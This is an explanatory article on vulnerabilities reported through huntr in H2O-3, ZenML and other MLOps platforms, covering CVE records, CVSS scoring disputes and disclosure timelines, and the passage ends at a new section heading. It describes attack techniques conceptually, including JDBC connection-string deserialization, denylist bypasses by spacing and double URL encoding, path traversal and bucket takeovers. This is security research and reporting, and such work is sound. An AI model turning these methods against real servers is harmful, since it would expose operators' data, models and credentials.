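# Vulnerabilities reported through huntr in H2O-3, ZenML, Kubeflow and other MLOps platforms

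## What MLOps platforms do, and how huntr handled vulnerability reports

An MLOps platform is software that runs the machine learning workflow, from storing data and tracking experiments to training models and serving them to users. Many of these platforms are open source, and from 2023 to mid-2026 the bug bounty platform huntr paid outside researchers to find security flaws in them. Many of the flaws huntr accepted became CVEs, which are public records of known vulnerabilities, each with its own identifier. Much of what outsiders know about the security of platforms such as H2O-3, ZenML and Kubeflow comes from these CVEs.

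H2O-3 is a web server that trains a model on data people upload, with little programming needed. Protect AI (2023), the security company that then owned huntr, put H2O-3 first in its November 2023 list of vulnerable tools.

ZenML is a Python framework for writing a machine learning workflow as a pipeline, a series of steps such as loading data, training and evaluation. *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), a study of attacks on MLOps platforms by the software supply chain company JFrog, lists ZenML among the model registries, which store each version of an organisation's models and provide the current one on request.

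Kubeflow runs pipelines on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers (isolated packages of software) across many machines. JFrog's sample Kubeflow pipeline reads datasets from Google's cloud storage, transforms them, then trains and evaluates a model.

### Why these platforms run code, and what an intruder can reach

MLOps platforms tend to hold credentials as well as data and models, because a pipeline that reads from cloud storage needs a key to that storage. According to Protect AI, the flaws on its list would likely lead to the theft of all three. An intruder who takes over a model registry can also reach other machines, because they trust the models it supplies. JFrog describes an attacker who plants hidden code in every model in a registry, so that each server or colleague that fetches the latest version runs the code.

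The platforms are also designed to run code. A pipeline is a program, so anyone allowed to create one can make the platform execute whatever it contains. Most model formats in use can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. In ordinary web software, remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's server over the network, is about the worst thing that can happen. On an MLOps platform, running users' code remotely is partly an intended feature, so security depends on who may run code and what that code can reach.

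JFrog found that Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, in their default configuration, let anyone with network access run code through the pipeline feature. How far a malicious model could reach depended on the product's design. KServe, which serves models to users, kept each model well isolated from the others. Seldon Core put all its models in one container, so a single malicious model could alter or steal the others.

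### Inherent flaws and implementation flaws

JFrog distinguishes inherent vulnerabilities, which come from the format or process itself, from implementation vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that a developer can patch. Its example of an inherent vulnerability is Python's pickle format, which stores program objects in a file. Loading an untrusted pickle can run an attacker's code, as the Python documentation warns. JFrog argues that few people would call a library function with "unpickle" in its name a vulnerability, because the danger is well known and can't be removed without removing the function. No CVE or patch is issued, so users must know about the danger on their own.

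Maintainers can move the line, though. A popular library for downloading datasets from the model-sharing site Hugging Face used to run a script from the dataset's own repository by default. In 2024 its maintainers changed it so that users must explicitly allow the script to run.

Missing logins are harder to classify. JFrog treats them as implementation flaws but acknowledges that most never receive a CVE. Ray, which spreads training over many machines, did receive one because it accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it. Its maintainers disputed the CVE because their documentation restricts Ray to "a strictly controlled network environment". JFrog thinks very few operators can meet that condition. Both positions are coherent, but a count of vulnerabilities would include Ray's missing login under JFrog's position and exclude it under the maintainers'.

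The patchable mistakes fall into a few classes. The most serious is remote code execution (RCE). Protect AI's example is H2O-3, which accepted Java models over the network and executed the code inside them. RCE often results from unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data in a way that can run an attacker's code. This can happen when a server opens a pickle file uploaded by a stranger. Path traversal uses a manipulated file path to reach files outside the permitted folder. For instance, an attacker might alter a request for an experiment's chart so that the server returns its private keys.

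In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, often inside a private network. Protect AI reported an SSRF vulnerability in Gradio, a toolkit for building web interfaces to models, where a function fetched any address a visitor supplied without checking it properly. Faulty permissions are another large class of vulnerability. In one ZenML case described by Protect AI, unauthorised users could raise their privileges to those of the server account.

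Developers sometimes respond to such flaws with a denylist, a filter that blocks listed dangerous inputs and allows everything else. If the list includes one dangerous setting but omits another that does the same thing, an attacker can use the omitted one.

### One report, from submission to publication

CVE-2024-2213 is a modest ZenML flaw with fairly complete documentation. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2024-2213*, someone with access to a logged-in user's session could change the account password without knowing the current one. An attacker could therefore take over the account permanently after a few minutes at an unlocked computer.

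Under huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, the researcher filled in a form, attached a proof of concept demonstrating that the vulnerability could be exploited, and described exactly how they had deployed the software. At first, only the researcher, the maintainers huntr had contacted and huntr's administrators could see the report. Huntr then invited the maintainers to accept or reject it. If nobody answered, huntr's staff were to decide within 45 days.

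Researchers earned a bounty when their report was accepted. Whoever fixed the flaw could earn one too, once a maintainer had confirmed the code change. After Protect AI bought it, huntr told researchers that it might multiply a bounty by up to ten if a flaw exposed models or training data. Huntr's 2026 announcement, *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, lists arguments over severity scores among the faults of the whole system.

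Huntr could issue the CVE because it was a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), a body allowed to assign CVE identifiers. The copy of the CVE record in GCVE (2024), a vulnerability database, shows huntr reserved the number on 6 March 2024 and published the record on 6 June, 92 days later. That fits the guidelines, under which huntr queues a report for publication 90 days after its creation unless the maintainers make a reasonable request for more time. The record links to the huntr report and to the change in ZenML's code.

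Many reports never got that far. Huntr rejected findings against live websites and accepted only those that a researcher had demonstrated on a self-hosted copy. It usually marked SSRF reports as informational if the attacker could see little of the response. It treated reports about local libraries that load pickle files the same way, except where the software let remote users upload such files to a server and so gain RCE. This rule is close to JFrog's distinction, and it means that the published reports are a filtered sample. Huntr also generally respected a maintainer's wish not to issue a CVE, but reserved the right to overrule it where many users faced a significant risk.

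The arrangement had drawbacks for maintainers. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve...* (2024) found that maintainers ranked private disclosure among the most important benefits of bug bounty reports. The problems they ranked as hardest were pressure to review and hunters who cared mainly about money or CVEs. Help with creating a CVE, the part of the process most visible to outsiders, came second from last among the features that maintainers found useful.

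### What a CVE record and a CVSS score establish

A CVE record means that a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) judged a vulnerability to exist. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a CNA needs "reasonable evidence", and if it cannot decide after an honest effort, it should assign the identifier anyway. The record must name at least one product that is or might be affected, describe the problem and cite a public reference. A record can be published without a fix, and it is not evidence that anyone has attacked a real system. A party that disagrees can open a dispute, which may lead to a "disputed" tag on the record.

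These rules took effect on 25 August 2026 and do not apply to older records. They affect the dispute over missing logins because CNAs should now treat a default setting that allows direct exploitation as a vulnerability, though they may make an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently documented. Ray's maintainers could still argue their case under that exception.

The affected versions listed in vulnerability records can be especially unreliable. The description of CVE-2024-2213 lists ZenML versions 0.55.4 and earlier as affected, but the field that software scanners read covers everything before 0.56.3, so the record is inconsistent about the versions in between. For CVE-2023-6016, an RCE flaw in H2O-3, the GCVE entry gives the affected range as "unspecified" up to "latest", so readers cannot tell which release, if any, is safe.

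A record usually comes with a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker can use the flaw and what damage it allows. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or more count as critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." NVD scores only the innate features of a flaw, so a flaw gets the same score on a test server on a closed network as on a production server facing the internet. When a vendor withholds details, NVD assumes the worst case, and a flaw with no published details gets a 10.

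Careful assessors can also score the same flaw differently. Intruder's *CVE-2023-6016* lists two scores for the H2O-3 flaw, 10 from huntr and 9.8 from NVD. Both judged that the attack is easy, works over the network, and needs neither a login nor a victim's help, and both rated every type of damage as high. They disagreed on whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. NVD thought it doesn't, so the subtotals for impact (5.9) and ease of exploitation (3.9) add up to 9.8. Huntr thought it does, which raises the impact to 6.0 and multiplies the sum by 1.08. The result is about 10.7, which the formula caps at 10. The difference matters little here, but it comes from a judgement about architecture rather than a measurement.

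In April 2026 NIST, the standards agency that runs NVD, stopped trying to analyse every CVE. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA had supplied one (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so huntr's last CVEs may have only huntr's score. A separate measure, the EPSS score, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days.

### From general bounty platform to closure

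Huntr did not originally focus on AI. Its early project description, written when it was a project of a company called 418sec, uses the general-purpose JavaScript library lodash as a sample entry. In April 2021, the CVE Program's *New CNA* (2021) announced that huntr.dev, based in the UK, had become a numbering authority, which can assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in third-party code reported to it. Huntr at first played a small part in judging those reports because, under its older *Terms of Service*, researchers and maintainers usually decided between themselves whether a report was valid.

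Protect AI bought huntr in August 2023, moved it to huntr.com and limited new bounties to software that affects AI systems. It promised that a maintainer or a huntr employee would review every report before a CVE was published. Protect AI also sold products for securing AI systems, and its monthly vulnerability reports helped advertise them. This commercial interest is a reason to read phrases such as "complete system takeovers" cautiously, but not to doubt a flaw that a maintainer confirmed and fixed.

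Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, acquired huntr in July 2025. Huntr stopped taking new submissions to its open-source programme on 30 June 2026 and planned to lock all existing ones on 31 July. Reports it had not processed by then would stay private and receive no further review or bounty. Huntr did not say how many there were, so an unknown number of alleged flaws has no public record. A separate programme for flaws in model file formats stayed open, and huntr's main business became contests in which participants try to trick AI agents into forbidden actions.

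Huntr's stated reasons were slow review, duplicate reports, long write-ups and, above all, the burden on maintainers. It did not mention AI-written reports, but other organizations did. In *huntr.com discontinued*, the Apache Software Foundation announced that it would no longer accept reports through huntr because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". The foundation believed that language models had partly written most of the reports it received from any source, and it found huntr's especially sloppy. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) says that Google paused its open-source bounty because of a flood of AI submissions. The same pressure seems likely to have affected huntr, though huntr has not confirmed it.

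Huntr kept publishing almost until the lock. OSV's *CVE-2026-11922* (2026), which describes a ZenML flaw that let attackers evade the limit on password guesses, appeared on 24 July and cites a huntr report page. Huntr promised researchers and maintainers access to their old reports until 30 August 2026, guaranteed nothing after the end of October, and advised them to export what they wanted to keep. It made no separate promise about the public pages, and whether they still open is unconfirmed. The CVE Program asks CNAs to consider the long-term availability of their references, for example by archiving them, but does not require them to do so. For the two ZenML flaws, the linked code changes on GitHub would still be available if huntr's pages disappeared. Readers of the H2O-3 record would have much less to rely on, because it has only a one-sentence description and no usable version range.

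## The H2O-3 reports: open file access, code execution and repeated filter bypasses

Huntr first publicised problems in H2O-3 in 2023. Users can start the H2O-3 server, made by H2O.ai, by running a downloaded Java file called h2o.jar or from a Python or R session. According to huntr's *H2O Exposes Entire Filesystem*, a server started from the jar file accepted connections from the whole network and required no login. Anyone who could reach it could list the files and folders on the machine and read or overwrite any file. The current version was then 3.42.0.1, and no fix existed.

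These abilities came from ordinary H2O-3 features that suggest file paths as a user types, import data from disk and save results to disk. H2O-3 applied none of the limits that a server open to strangers needs. It overwrote files only with CSV output, so an attacker could destroy a file or poison a dataset but could not easily plant a working program.

Huntr illustrated the danger with a hypothetical case. An engineer starts H2O-3 on a work laptop, and an intern elsewhere in the company opens a phishing attachment that lets an attacker into the company network. The attacker finds the H2O-3 page and takes the engineer's data, models and cloud keys. A firewall at the network's edge does not prevent this, because the attacker is already inside.

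### Why huntr rejected the local-use defence

Huntr found no warning in H2O-3's documentation against exposing the server. It had expected one, since H2O.ai might have meant H2O-3 for one person on one machine, who can read all those files anyway. Huntr accepted that such a restriction would remove most of the problem. But it also pointed out that H2O-3 supports several login methods, which implies that several people are supposed to share a server.

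The jar file's behaviour is the better argument. A tool for local use has no reason to listen on the network, yet anyone who followed the quick-start guide got a server that did. Even an option that appeared to restrict the server to the local machine left it exposed. The only safe method reported was to start H2O-3 from code and leave its default local-only setting unchanged.

Huntr contacted the maintainers several times over several months and got no answer. Even after the publicity, version 3.46.0.9 still listened on every network interface by default and required no login, according to *H2O-3 Unauthenticated RCE via PostgreSQL JDBC socketFactory*, a 2026 analysis by the network security company SonicWall.

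### The CVEs of November 2023

Four H2O-3 CVEs appeared on 16 November 2023, after Protect AI had given the maintainers at least 45 days' notice. CVE-2023-6038 covers the file reading described above. Aqua Security's *CVE-2023-6038* (2023) confirms that the flaw was present in the default installation and required no login. An attacker could read any file that the account running H2O-3 could read, so the damage depended partly on how the operator had set up that account.

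CVE-2023-6016 is more serious because it gave an attacker control of the server. H2O-3 can save a trained model as Java code, called a POJO ("plain old Java object"). Using the model runs the code, and an attacker can add instructions to it without changing the model's predictions. In an early article, Huntr explained this danger but said that such models could not be uploaded to an H2O-3 server, so they would be useful mainly as email attachments for deceiving engineers. The CVE showed that this was wrong. Its GCVE record describes remote code execution through H2O-3's own feature for importing these models. SecurityWeek's *Over a Dozen Exploitable Vulnerabilities Found in AI/ML Tools* links the flaw to the default settings, which let anyone supply a model without logging in.

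The article had described another format, H2O-3's binary models, as more suspect. These models contain stored Java objects, and the article reported a failed attempt to hide code in one. JFrog succeeded the following year. Its *H2O Model Deserialization RCE* (2024) explains the flaw, CVE-2024-6960. H2O-3 rebuilt the objects in a binary model without restricting their type, so a crafted model could run an attacker's code.

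CVE-2023-6017 is a different kind of flaw, which GCVE (2023) lists as "H2O S3 Bucket Takeover". S3 is Amazon's file storage service, and a bucket is a named storage area within it. A takeover is possible when software still refers to a bucket that its owner has given up. An attacker can register the free name and supply files to anyone who follows the old reference. Blocking incoming connections to an H2O-3 server does not prevent this, because the victim's own machine fetches the file. Another H2O-3 bucket takeover, CVE-2024-1456, followed in April 2024.

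The remaining November record, CVE-2023-6013, concerns a web page flaw. Protect AI reported that the flaw let strangers make H2O-3 run JavaScript that read other users' data or files on the server.

### The 23 CVEs by class and date

By August 2026 the vulnerability list *h2oai/h2o-3* contained 23 CVEs. The table groups them by their titles and publication dates.

| Flaw class | 2023 | 2024 | 20 March 2025 | September 2025 | 2026 | Total |
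|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution, including unsafe deserialization | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Listing, reading, writing or encrypting files | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Denial of service | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| S3 bucket takeover | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 23 |

Two entries listed under files could also go in other categories. CVE-2023-6013 is there because its title describes file access, but its technical category is cross-site scripting. CVE-2024-10572 combines file writing with denial of service.

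Ten of the 23 came out on a single day, 20 March 2025. The shared date reflects huntr's publishing schedule more than a sudden decline in the software, since all ten identifiers date from 2024. Five of the ten let an attacker make the server unusable. Two of these exploit text patterns that take extremely long to evaluate, and the other three involve highly compressed data, unlimited use of resources, and waiting on a remote system without a time limit. In a more unusual file flaw, CVE-2024-6863, H2O-3 exposed an encryption tool. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Ai.h2o/H2o-Core package*, an attacker could use it to encrypt any file on the server with a key of their choice, as ransomware does.

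The list does not show who assigned each CVE. The individual records confirm that huntr assigned six: CVE-2023-6016, CVE-2023-6017, CVE-2024-10553, CVE-2025-6507, CVE-2025-6544 and CVE-2026-3960. The other 17 probably came from huntr too, because the list uses the product name in huntr's records and omits several H2O-3 flaws that received CVEs through other routes, including JFrog's binary-model flaw. H2O-3 therefore has more than 23 CVEs in total.

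### The database import: one weakness, four huntr CVEs

H2O-3 can load a table directly from a database. The user supplies a connection string, a line of text that gives the database's type, address and optional settings. H2O-3 uses JDBC, a standard Java interface, to pass the string to a driver, the library that communicates with that type of database.

The weakness is in the connection string's settings. Most are harmless, such as a time limit, but some drivers accept settings that make them rebuild objects received from the database, read local files or load code by name. Whoever writes the connection string can choose those settings and can also direct the server to a database they control. A default H2O-3 server could accept a connection string from anyone on the network.

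MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program, described this problem in September 2024 in *CVE-2024-45758* (2024). Huntr's equivalent record, CVE-2024-10553, followed in March 2025. OSV's *CVE-2024-10553* (2025) lists a CVSS score of 9.8. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-10553* (2025), the attack worked if the server had a MySQL or PostgreSQL driver, and version 3.46.0.6 fixed the vulnerability.

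H2O.ai's defence was a denylist of dangerous settings, and H2O-3 searched the connection string for their names before opening a connection. SonicWall traces many of the MySQL entries on the list to security work in 2024. People who had not logged in could still use the import feature and write the entire connection string themselves.

The next two CVEs bypassed the search without using any new setting. In CVE-2025-6507, the attacker changed the spacing between settings. H2O-3 searched for a fixed text pattern, so the extra spaces prevented a match, but the driver evidently still accepted the setting. *H2O-3 JDBC Deserialization Vulnerability (CVE-2025-6507)*, an advisory from the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, calls it a bypass of both 2024 CVEs. Version 3.46.0.8 fixed the flaw, according to GCVE (2025).

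CVE-2025-6544 relied on double URL encoding. URL encoding replaces a character with a percent sign and a code, and double encoding encodes the result again. If software decodes the text once before checking it, and a later component decodes it again, a forbidden word appears only after the check. NSFOCUS's *H2O-3 JDBC Deserialization Vulnerability (CVE-2025-6544)* describes the flaw as a bypass of CVE-2025-6507.

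The dates suggest that H2O.ai might have dealt with CVE-2025-6507 and CVE-2025-6544 together. Huntr reserved both identifiers on 23 June 2025, about ten hours apart (GCVE, 2025, records the later reservation). It published the first on 1 September and the second on 21 September. It is unclear whether one release fixed both, because GitLab lists CVE-2025-6544 as affecting versions up to 3.46.0.7, while NSFOCUS includes 3.46.0.8.

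In either case, Java developers had to wait for 3.46.0.8. Snyk's *ai.h2o:h2o-core vulnerabilities* shows that it reached Maven, the usual source of Java libraries, on 8 October 2025. For more than five weeks before then, the public record of CVE-2025-6507 named a fixed version that was not available there. A third deserialization flaw, CVE-2025-5662, became public on 2 September, but it is unclear from its title whether it involves the database import.

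An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-3960 without disguising any settings. SonicWall found that the denylist in 3.46.0.9 covered dangerous settings for MySQL and a few for H2, a small Java database unrelated to H2O.ai, but none for PostgreSQL. An attacker could therefore request a PostgreSQL connection and use that driver's setting for loading code. The omission is hard to excuse because the public description of CVE-2024-10553 had named PostgreSQL drivers a year earlier. H2O.ai added the missing settings to the denylist in 3.46.0.10, and SonicWall confirmed that its test attack worked on the old version and failed on the new one.

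A server running an old version was open to this attack only if it also had two libraries, the PostgreSQL driver and Spring Context, which is part of a widely used Java framework. SonicWall says that production systems commonly have both, but gives no figures. It calls an older PostgreSQL driver an optional condition, but its own explanation implies that the driver's version matters a great deal. Versions 42.6 and earlier create the requested object before checking its type, while versions 42.7 and later stop before the harmful code runs. The server must also be able to fetch a file from the attacker's machine, which many company networks could prevent.

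These conditions may partly explain why the severity scores in the GCVE (2026) record differ, with 5.9 from huntr and 9.8 from NVD. Huntr rated the attack as difficult, which is defensible given the libraries it needs. But huntr also rated the effect on the confidentiality and integrity of data as zero, which contradicts its own description of an attacker being able to run any code on the server. NVD's assessment of the damage fits that description better.

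### What an allowlist or a mandatory login would change

Each fix addressed only the reported input. After CVE-2024-10553, H2O-3 blocked certain words. The 2025 bypasses worked because the text H2O-3 checked differed from the text the driver finally used, so H2O.ai made the check stricter. The stricter check for MySQL settings still didn't block PostgreSQL settings that were missing from the blocklist.

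GCVE (2025) also lists CVE-2025-10768, a flaw in the same import feature when it uses the driver for IBM's DB2 database. VulDB, another body that assigns CVEs, published it on the day huntr published the double-encoding flaw. SonicWall's description of the additions in 3.46.0.10 covers PostgreSQL and one more MySQL setting but not DB2, so the DB2 route may have stayed open in that release.

With an allowlist, H2O-3 would accept only approved drivers and settings. This would have blocked the PostgreSQL attack even if nobody at H2O.ai had known that the setting was dangerous. Mistakes in the list would also more often cause failed connections, which users report, than unnoticed security holes.

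Tricks with spaces and encoding could still get past an allowlist if the software checks one version of the text and uses another. In a safer design, users would enter the database type, address and name separately, and H2O-3 would check each one and assemble the connection string itself. Some users would lose unusual settings they rely on, or would need an administrator to approve them. That is a real drawback for a data tool, but a small one compared with losing the server.

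A mandatory login would leave the faulty database import in place, but only people with an account or a stolen password could exploit it, rather than everyone on the network. It would also have protected against many of the file flaws, which no change to the import could do. H2O-3 already supports logins through company directories and other systems, so H2O.ai would mainly have to change the default. A data scientist who wants to build a model quickly would then have to set up an account first, but H2O.ai could avoid this by requiring a login only when the server accepts connections from other machines.

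### Writing any data to any file

Huntr's 2023 article had also identified a possible route from file writing to code execution. H2O-3 had many functions that saved files, but those examined for the article always forced the output into some format, and the article urged readers to look for one that didn't. CVE-2024-5986 is such a case. According to *CVE-2024-5986* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, H2O-3 could treat an attacker's text as the column heading of an empty table and then export the table to any location. Because the table had no data rows, the file contained only the attacker's text. An attacker could use this to replace a script that the server later runs, or a key that controls remote login.

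The flaw affected version 3.46.0.1 and has a score of 9.1. Huntr reserved the identifier in June 2024 but did not publish the record until 2 February 2026, about 20 months later instead of the usual 90 days. There is no public explanation for the delay. During that time, operators had no public warning about one of the worst flaws on the list, while anyone who learned of it privately could have exploited it.

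### H2O.ai's response

H2O.ai eventually responded to the 2023 reports in version 3.46.0.1. According to its *H2O-3 Blogs* page, that release turned off the import of Java models by default in response to CVE-2023-6016. For CVE-2023-6038 and CVE-2023-6569, it added an option that lets operators restrict which files H2O-3 can read and write. Upgrading is enough to get the first protection, but operators must configure the file filter themselves. CVE-2024-5986 affected the release that introduced the filter.

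H2O.ai also states its general position on the page: "H2O should always be deployed behind firewalls and in protected clusters." The company complains that many reports assume an unprotected server. This fairly describes most of the 23 CVEs, and following the advice does avoid a great deal of risk. But the advice leaves users to correct a default that H2O.ai chose and could change, and it offers little protection against an attacker who already controls a machine behind the firewall.

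By 2026 H2O.ai was handling at least some reports faster. Huntr reserved CVE-2026-3960 on 11 March 2026, and the company released the fix the next day, six weeks before the flaw became public. The company's *Release notes for 3.46.0.10* (2026) mention the newly blocked PostgreSQL settings in one line, but not the CVE number or code execution. The security file updated alongside them lists two known vulnerabilities, both in third-party libraries, as not affecting H2O-3. An administrator who relied on these documents would have had little reason to treat the upgrade as urgent.

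Other reports apparently went unanswered. VulDB's record of the DB2 flaw and three notices from 17 May 2026 all state that the vendor did not respond. Two of those notices concern problems similar to ones reported earlier. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8750* (2026) describes an information leak through file import, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8751* (2026) describes unsafe deserialization of binary models, the route JFrog had reported two years before. The claims that the vendor did not respond come only from the reporting side, but they resemble huntr's experience in 2023.

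The third notice, CVE-2026-8752, describes a way around the fix for Java models. H2O.ai had disabled the import with a server property, but according to the record in GCVE (2026), the flaw is in a built-in command for setting properties. According to Snyk's *Incorrect Privilege Assignment Affecting ai.h2o:h2o-core package, versions [0,]* (2026), an attacker can turn the import back on, upload a malicious model and run code. Snyk says the problem is in logic that runs before login, so requiring a password might not prevent the attack.

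In its 2026 post *changes coming to h2o 3 open source*, H2O.ai promises to release fixes for critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities in the free edition as soon as they are ready, and other security fixes on the normal schedule. It also introduces a paid edition, H2O-3 Secure, and lists "enterprise class authentication" and access control among the customer demands this edition addresses. Support for running H2O-3 on Kubernetes moves to the paid edition from version 3.46.0.12. The post does not announce a mandatory login for the free edition.

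Version 3.46.0.12 was the latest release in August 2026. Snyk's *h2o@3.46.0.12* lists two vulnerabilities in it that had no fixed version. One is the flaw that re-enables Java models. The other is the file-path lookup from huntr's 2023 article, which still let an attacker list the contents of the server's disk.

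## The reports on ZenML, Kubeflow and smaller platforms

Unlike H2O-3, ZenML requires users to log in by default, so most ZenML reports involve someone who already has an account, or has got into somebody else's session, and can then do more than they should. Corgea, a software security company, lists 23 ZenML advisories, but nine CVEs appear twice, leaving 14 distinct advisories. At least two more followed in 2026.

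The table covers the main ones. "Probably huntr" marks CVEs whose descriptions use huntr's name for the product, zenml-io/zenml, but whose assigner is unconfirmed.

| CVE | What an attacker could do | CVSS score | Fixed in | Assigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-25723 | Take over an account by "activating" it | 8.8 | 0.46.7 and three older versions | MITRE |
| CVE-2024-2083 | Read files outside the permitted folder | 9.9 | 0.55.5 | huntr |
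| CVE-2024-2035 | Deactivate any user | 6.5 | 0.56.2 | huntr |
| CVE-2024-2260 | Reuse a login token after logout | 4.2 | 0.56.2 | Probably huntr |
| CVE-2024-2213 | Change a password without the old one | 3.3 | 0.56.3 | huntr |
| CVE-2024-4311 | Guess the current password without limit | 5.4 | 0.57.0rc2 | Probably huntr |
| CVE-2024-4680 | Stay logged in after a password change | 3.9 | Still listed for 0.94.0 | Probably huntr |
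| CVE-2025-8406 | Write files outside the permitted folder | 6.3 or 7.8 | 0.84.2 | huntr |
| CVE-2026-11922 | Get round the limit on password guesses | 6.5 | After 0.94.2 | Probably huntr |

Attackers could exploit at least one ZenML flaw without an account. GitLab's *CVE-2024-9340* (2025) describes a malformed request that sent version 0.66.0 into an endless loop and made the server unusable for everyone. The affected parts included the login function. The record was published on 20 March 2025, the same day as ten of the H2O-3 CVEs.

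### Users with power over other accounts

ZenML's API, through which programs control the server, includes a function for updating a user's details. In version 0.55.3, ZenML checked that the caller had logged in, but not that the caller was allowed to change that user's details. Anyone with an account could therefore deactivate anyone else's, including an administrator's. This vulnerability is CVE-2024-2035, and NVD's *CVE-2024-2035* (2024) lists huntr as its source.

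ZenML may not have had any administrator accounts to deactivate. Snyk's *zenml@0.5.0 vulnerabilities* includes a note, on another flaw in the same version, that ZenML had no administrator accounts or roles and that all accounts had access to the same information. If the note is right, the CVE description overstates the flaw, because the attacker would only be locking out a user with the same access. But one stolen password would then also have exposed everything that any user could see, which seems a bigger problem than the flaw.

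Some of the ZenML findings were very minor. In CVE-2024-2171, a user could hide harmful code in the address of a logo. The attack worked only if the victim right-clicked the logo and chose to open its address in a new tab.

According to Protect AI's *Privilege Escalation in User Account Management* (2024), an ordinary user of version 0.56.3 or earlier could mark their own account as a service account, a type meant for automated programs, and gain its privileges. Protect AI gives 0.57.0 as the fixed version. The entry shows no CVE number, so counts that rely on CVEs may omit it. Protect AI's paying customers could read the entry from 16 May 2024, and everyone else from 10 June.

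### Password changes and sessions

CVE-2024-2213, the flaw that let someone at an unlocked computer change the account's password, has one of the lowest scores in the table. Snyk's *Improper Authentication Affecting zenml package* (2024) credits Lê Ngọc Hoa with discovering it. The CVE Program record gives 0.56.3 as the fixed version, but problems with password changes continued after that fix.

ZenML 0.56.4 asked users for their current password before changing it, but allowed unlimited attempts. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-4311* (2024) explains that an attacker could keep guessing the password, then set a new one and take over the account. Miggo's *CVE-2024-4311*, an analysis of the code change, found that ZenML added a limiter to both functions that handle password changes.

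The limiter was also flawed. ZenML counted attempts by network address, and when the web server ran in a mode meant for use behind a proxy, it read that address from a part of the request that the sender controls. An attacker who claimed a new address for each guess never reached the limit. OSV lists this flaw, CVE-2026-11922, as affecting versions 0.57.0 to 0.94.2, so it dated from the limiter's first full release. The flaw also affected the login page, where an attacker needs no existing session.

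The repairs to H2O-3's database import followed the same pattern, but the ZenML flaw was less serious. An attacker who bypasses the limiter still has to guess a password, and guessing would fail against a long random one.

Two other flaws let sessions last too long. When a user logs in, ZenML issues a token, a piece of text that the browser then sends instead of the password. According to releasealert.dev's *zenml-io/zenml CVE History*, one flaw left these tokens valid after logout, so anyone who had copied one could keep using the account. Corgea's list identifies this flaw as CVE-2024-2260. Its official label, "session fixation", doesn't match the description, because the term usually means that an attacker plants a session identifier before the victim logs in.

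CVE-2024-4680 is the more awkward of the two because an intruder can stay logged in after the user changes the password, which is what most people do when they suspect a break-in. AKAOMA's *zenml CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* reports a test on a self-hosted server running version 0.56.3, in which someone changed the password in one browser and a second browser stayed logged in. Snyk's *zenml@0.94.0 vulnerabilities* still lists the problem for that much later version. The score of 3.9 seems low, since changing the password is also the usual remedy for several other flaws, but CVSS rates each flaw separately.

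### Files outside the permitted folder

CVE-2024-2083 has the highest score, listed as 9.9 in GitLab's *CVE-2024-2083* (2024). It affects the steps endpoint, the address where a ZenML server answers requests about the steps of a pipeline. A request could include a path to a step's logs. ZenML did not check the path for patterns that lead outside the permitted folder, so an attacker could make the server return other files. According to MITRE's *Directory Traversal in zenml-io/zenml* (2024), huntr assigned the CVE and published it on 16 April 2024, about six weeks after reserving the number.

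That score is hard to reconcile with the description. Under the CVSS formula, a flaw that only exposes data can score at most 8.6, so a 9.9 implies that an attacker could also damage data or disrupt the server. The description mentions neither. Perhaps the assessor was considering what an attacker could do with a cloud key found in one of the files. That is a reasonable concern on an MLOps platform, but it depends on whether the operator stores such keys there.

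CVE-2025-8406 lets an attacker write files. ZenML packs some pipeline data into compressed archives and unpacks them when a later step needs the data. Before unpacking, version 0.83.1 checked that every file would land inside the intended folder. But an archive can also contain links, which point to another place on the disk. The check did not reliably detect them, so a link that led outside the folder could pass. An attacker who overwrote an important file this way could then execute code.

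Huntr reserved the identifier on 31 July 2025 and published it on 5 October, according to MITRE's *Path Traversal in zenml-io/zenml* (2025). GitLab's *CVE-2025-8406* lists a score of 6.3, which assumes that the attack is difficult and needs a highly privileged account. OSV's *CVE-2025-8406* lists 7.8, which assumes that the attack is easy and needs no account. Both scores assume that a victim has to do something, such as load the archive. GitLab also lists every version from 0.81.0 as affected, while OSV lists only those from 0.83.1, so a team running 0.82 would get a warning only from GitLab.

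ZenML disclosed this repair in its release notes for 0.84.2. The notes, as collected by Ecosyste.ms, mention "critical security fixes" at the top and list the check on links as protection against path traversal.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-68772* (2026) describes a related problem in ZenML 0.94.6, which allows code execution through pickle files. Someone who can write to a team's shared storage replaces a saved file with a malicious one, and the code runs when a colleague or a pipeline loads it. Snyk's older list includes a critical flaw in the same part of ZenML, supposedly fixed in 0.55.5. The problem may never go away completely, because ZenML uses pickle to save objects that it has no special method for. That makes it close to what JFrog calls an inherent vulnerability. ZenML could still restrict who writes to the storage or verify files before loading them. The assigner of CVE-2026-68772 is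 unconfirmed.

### Two ZenML findings from outside huntr

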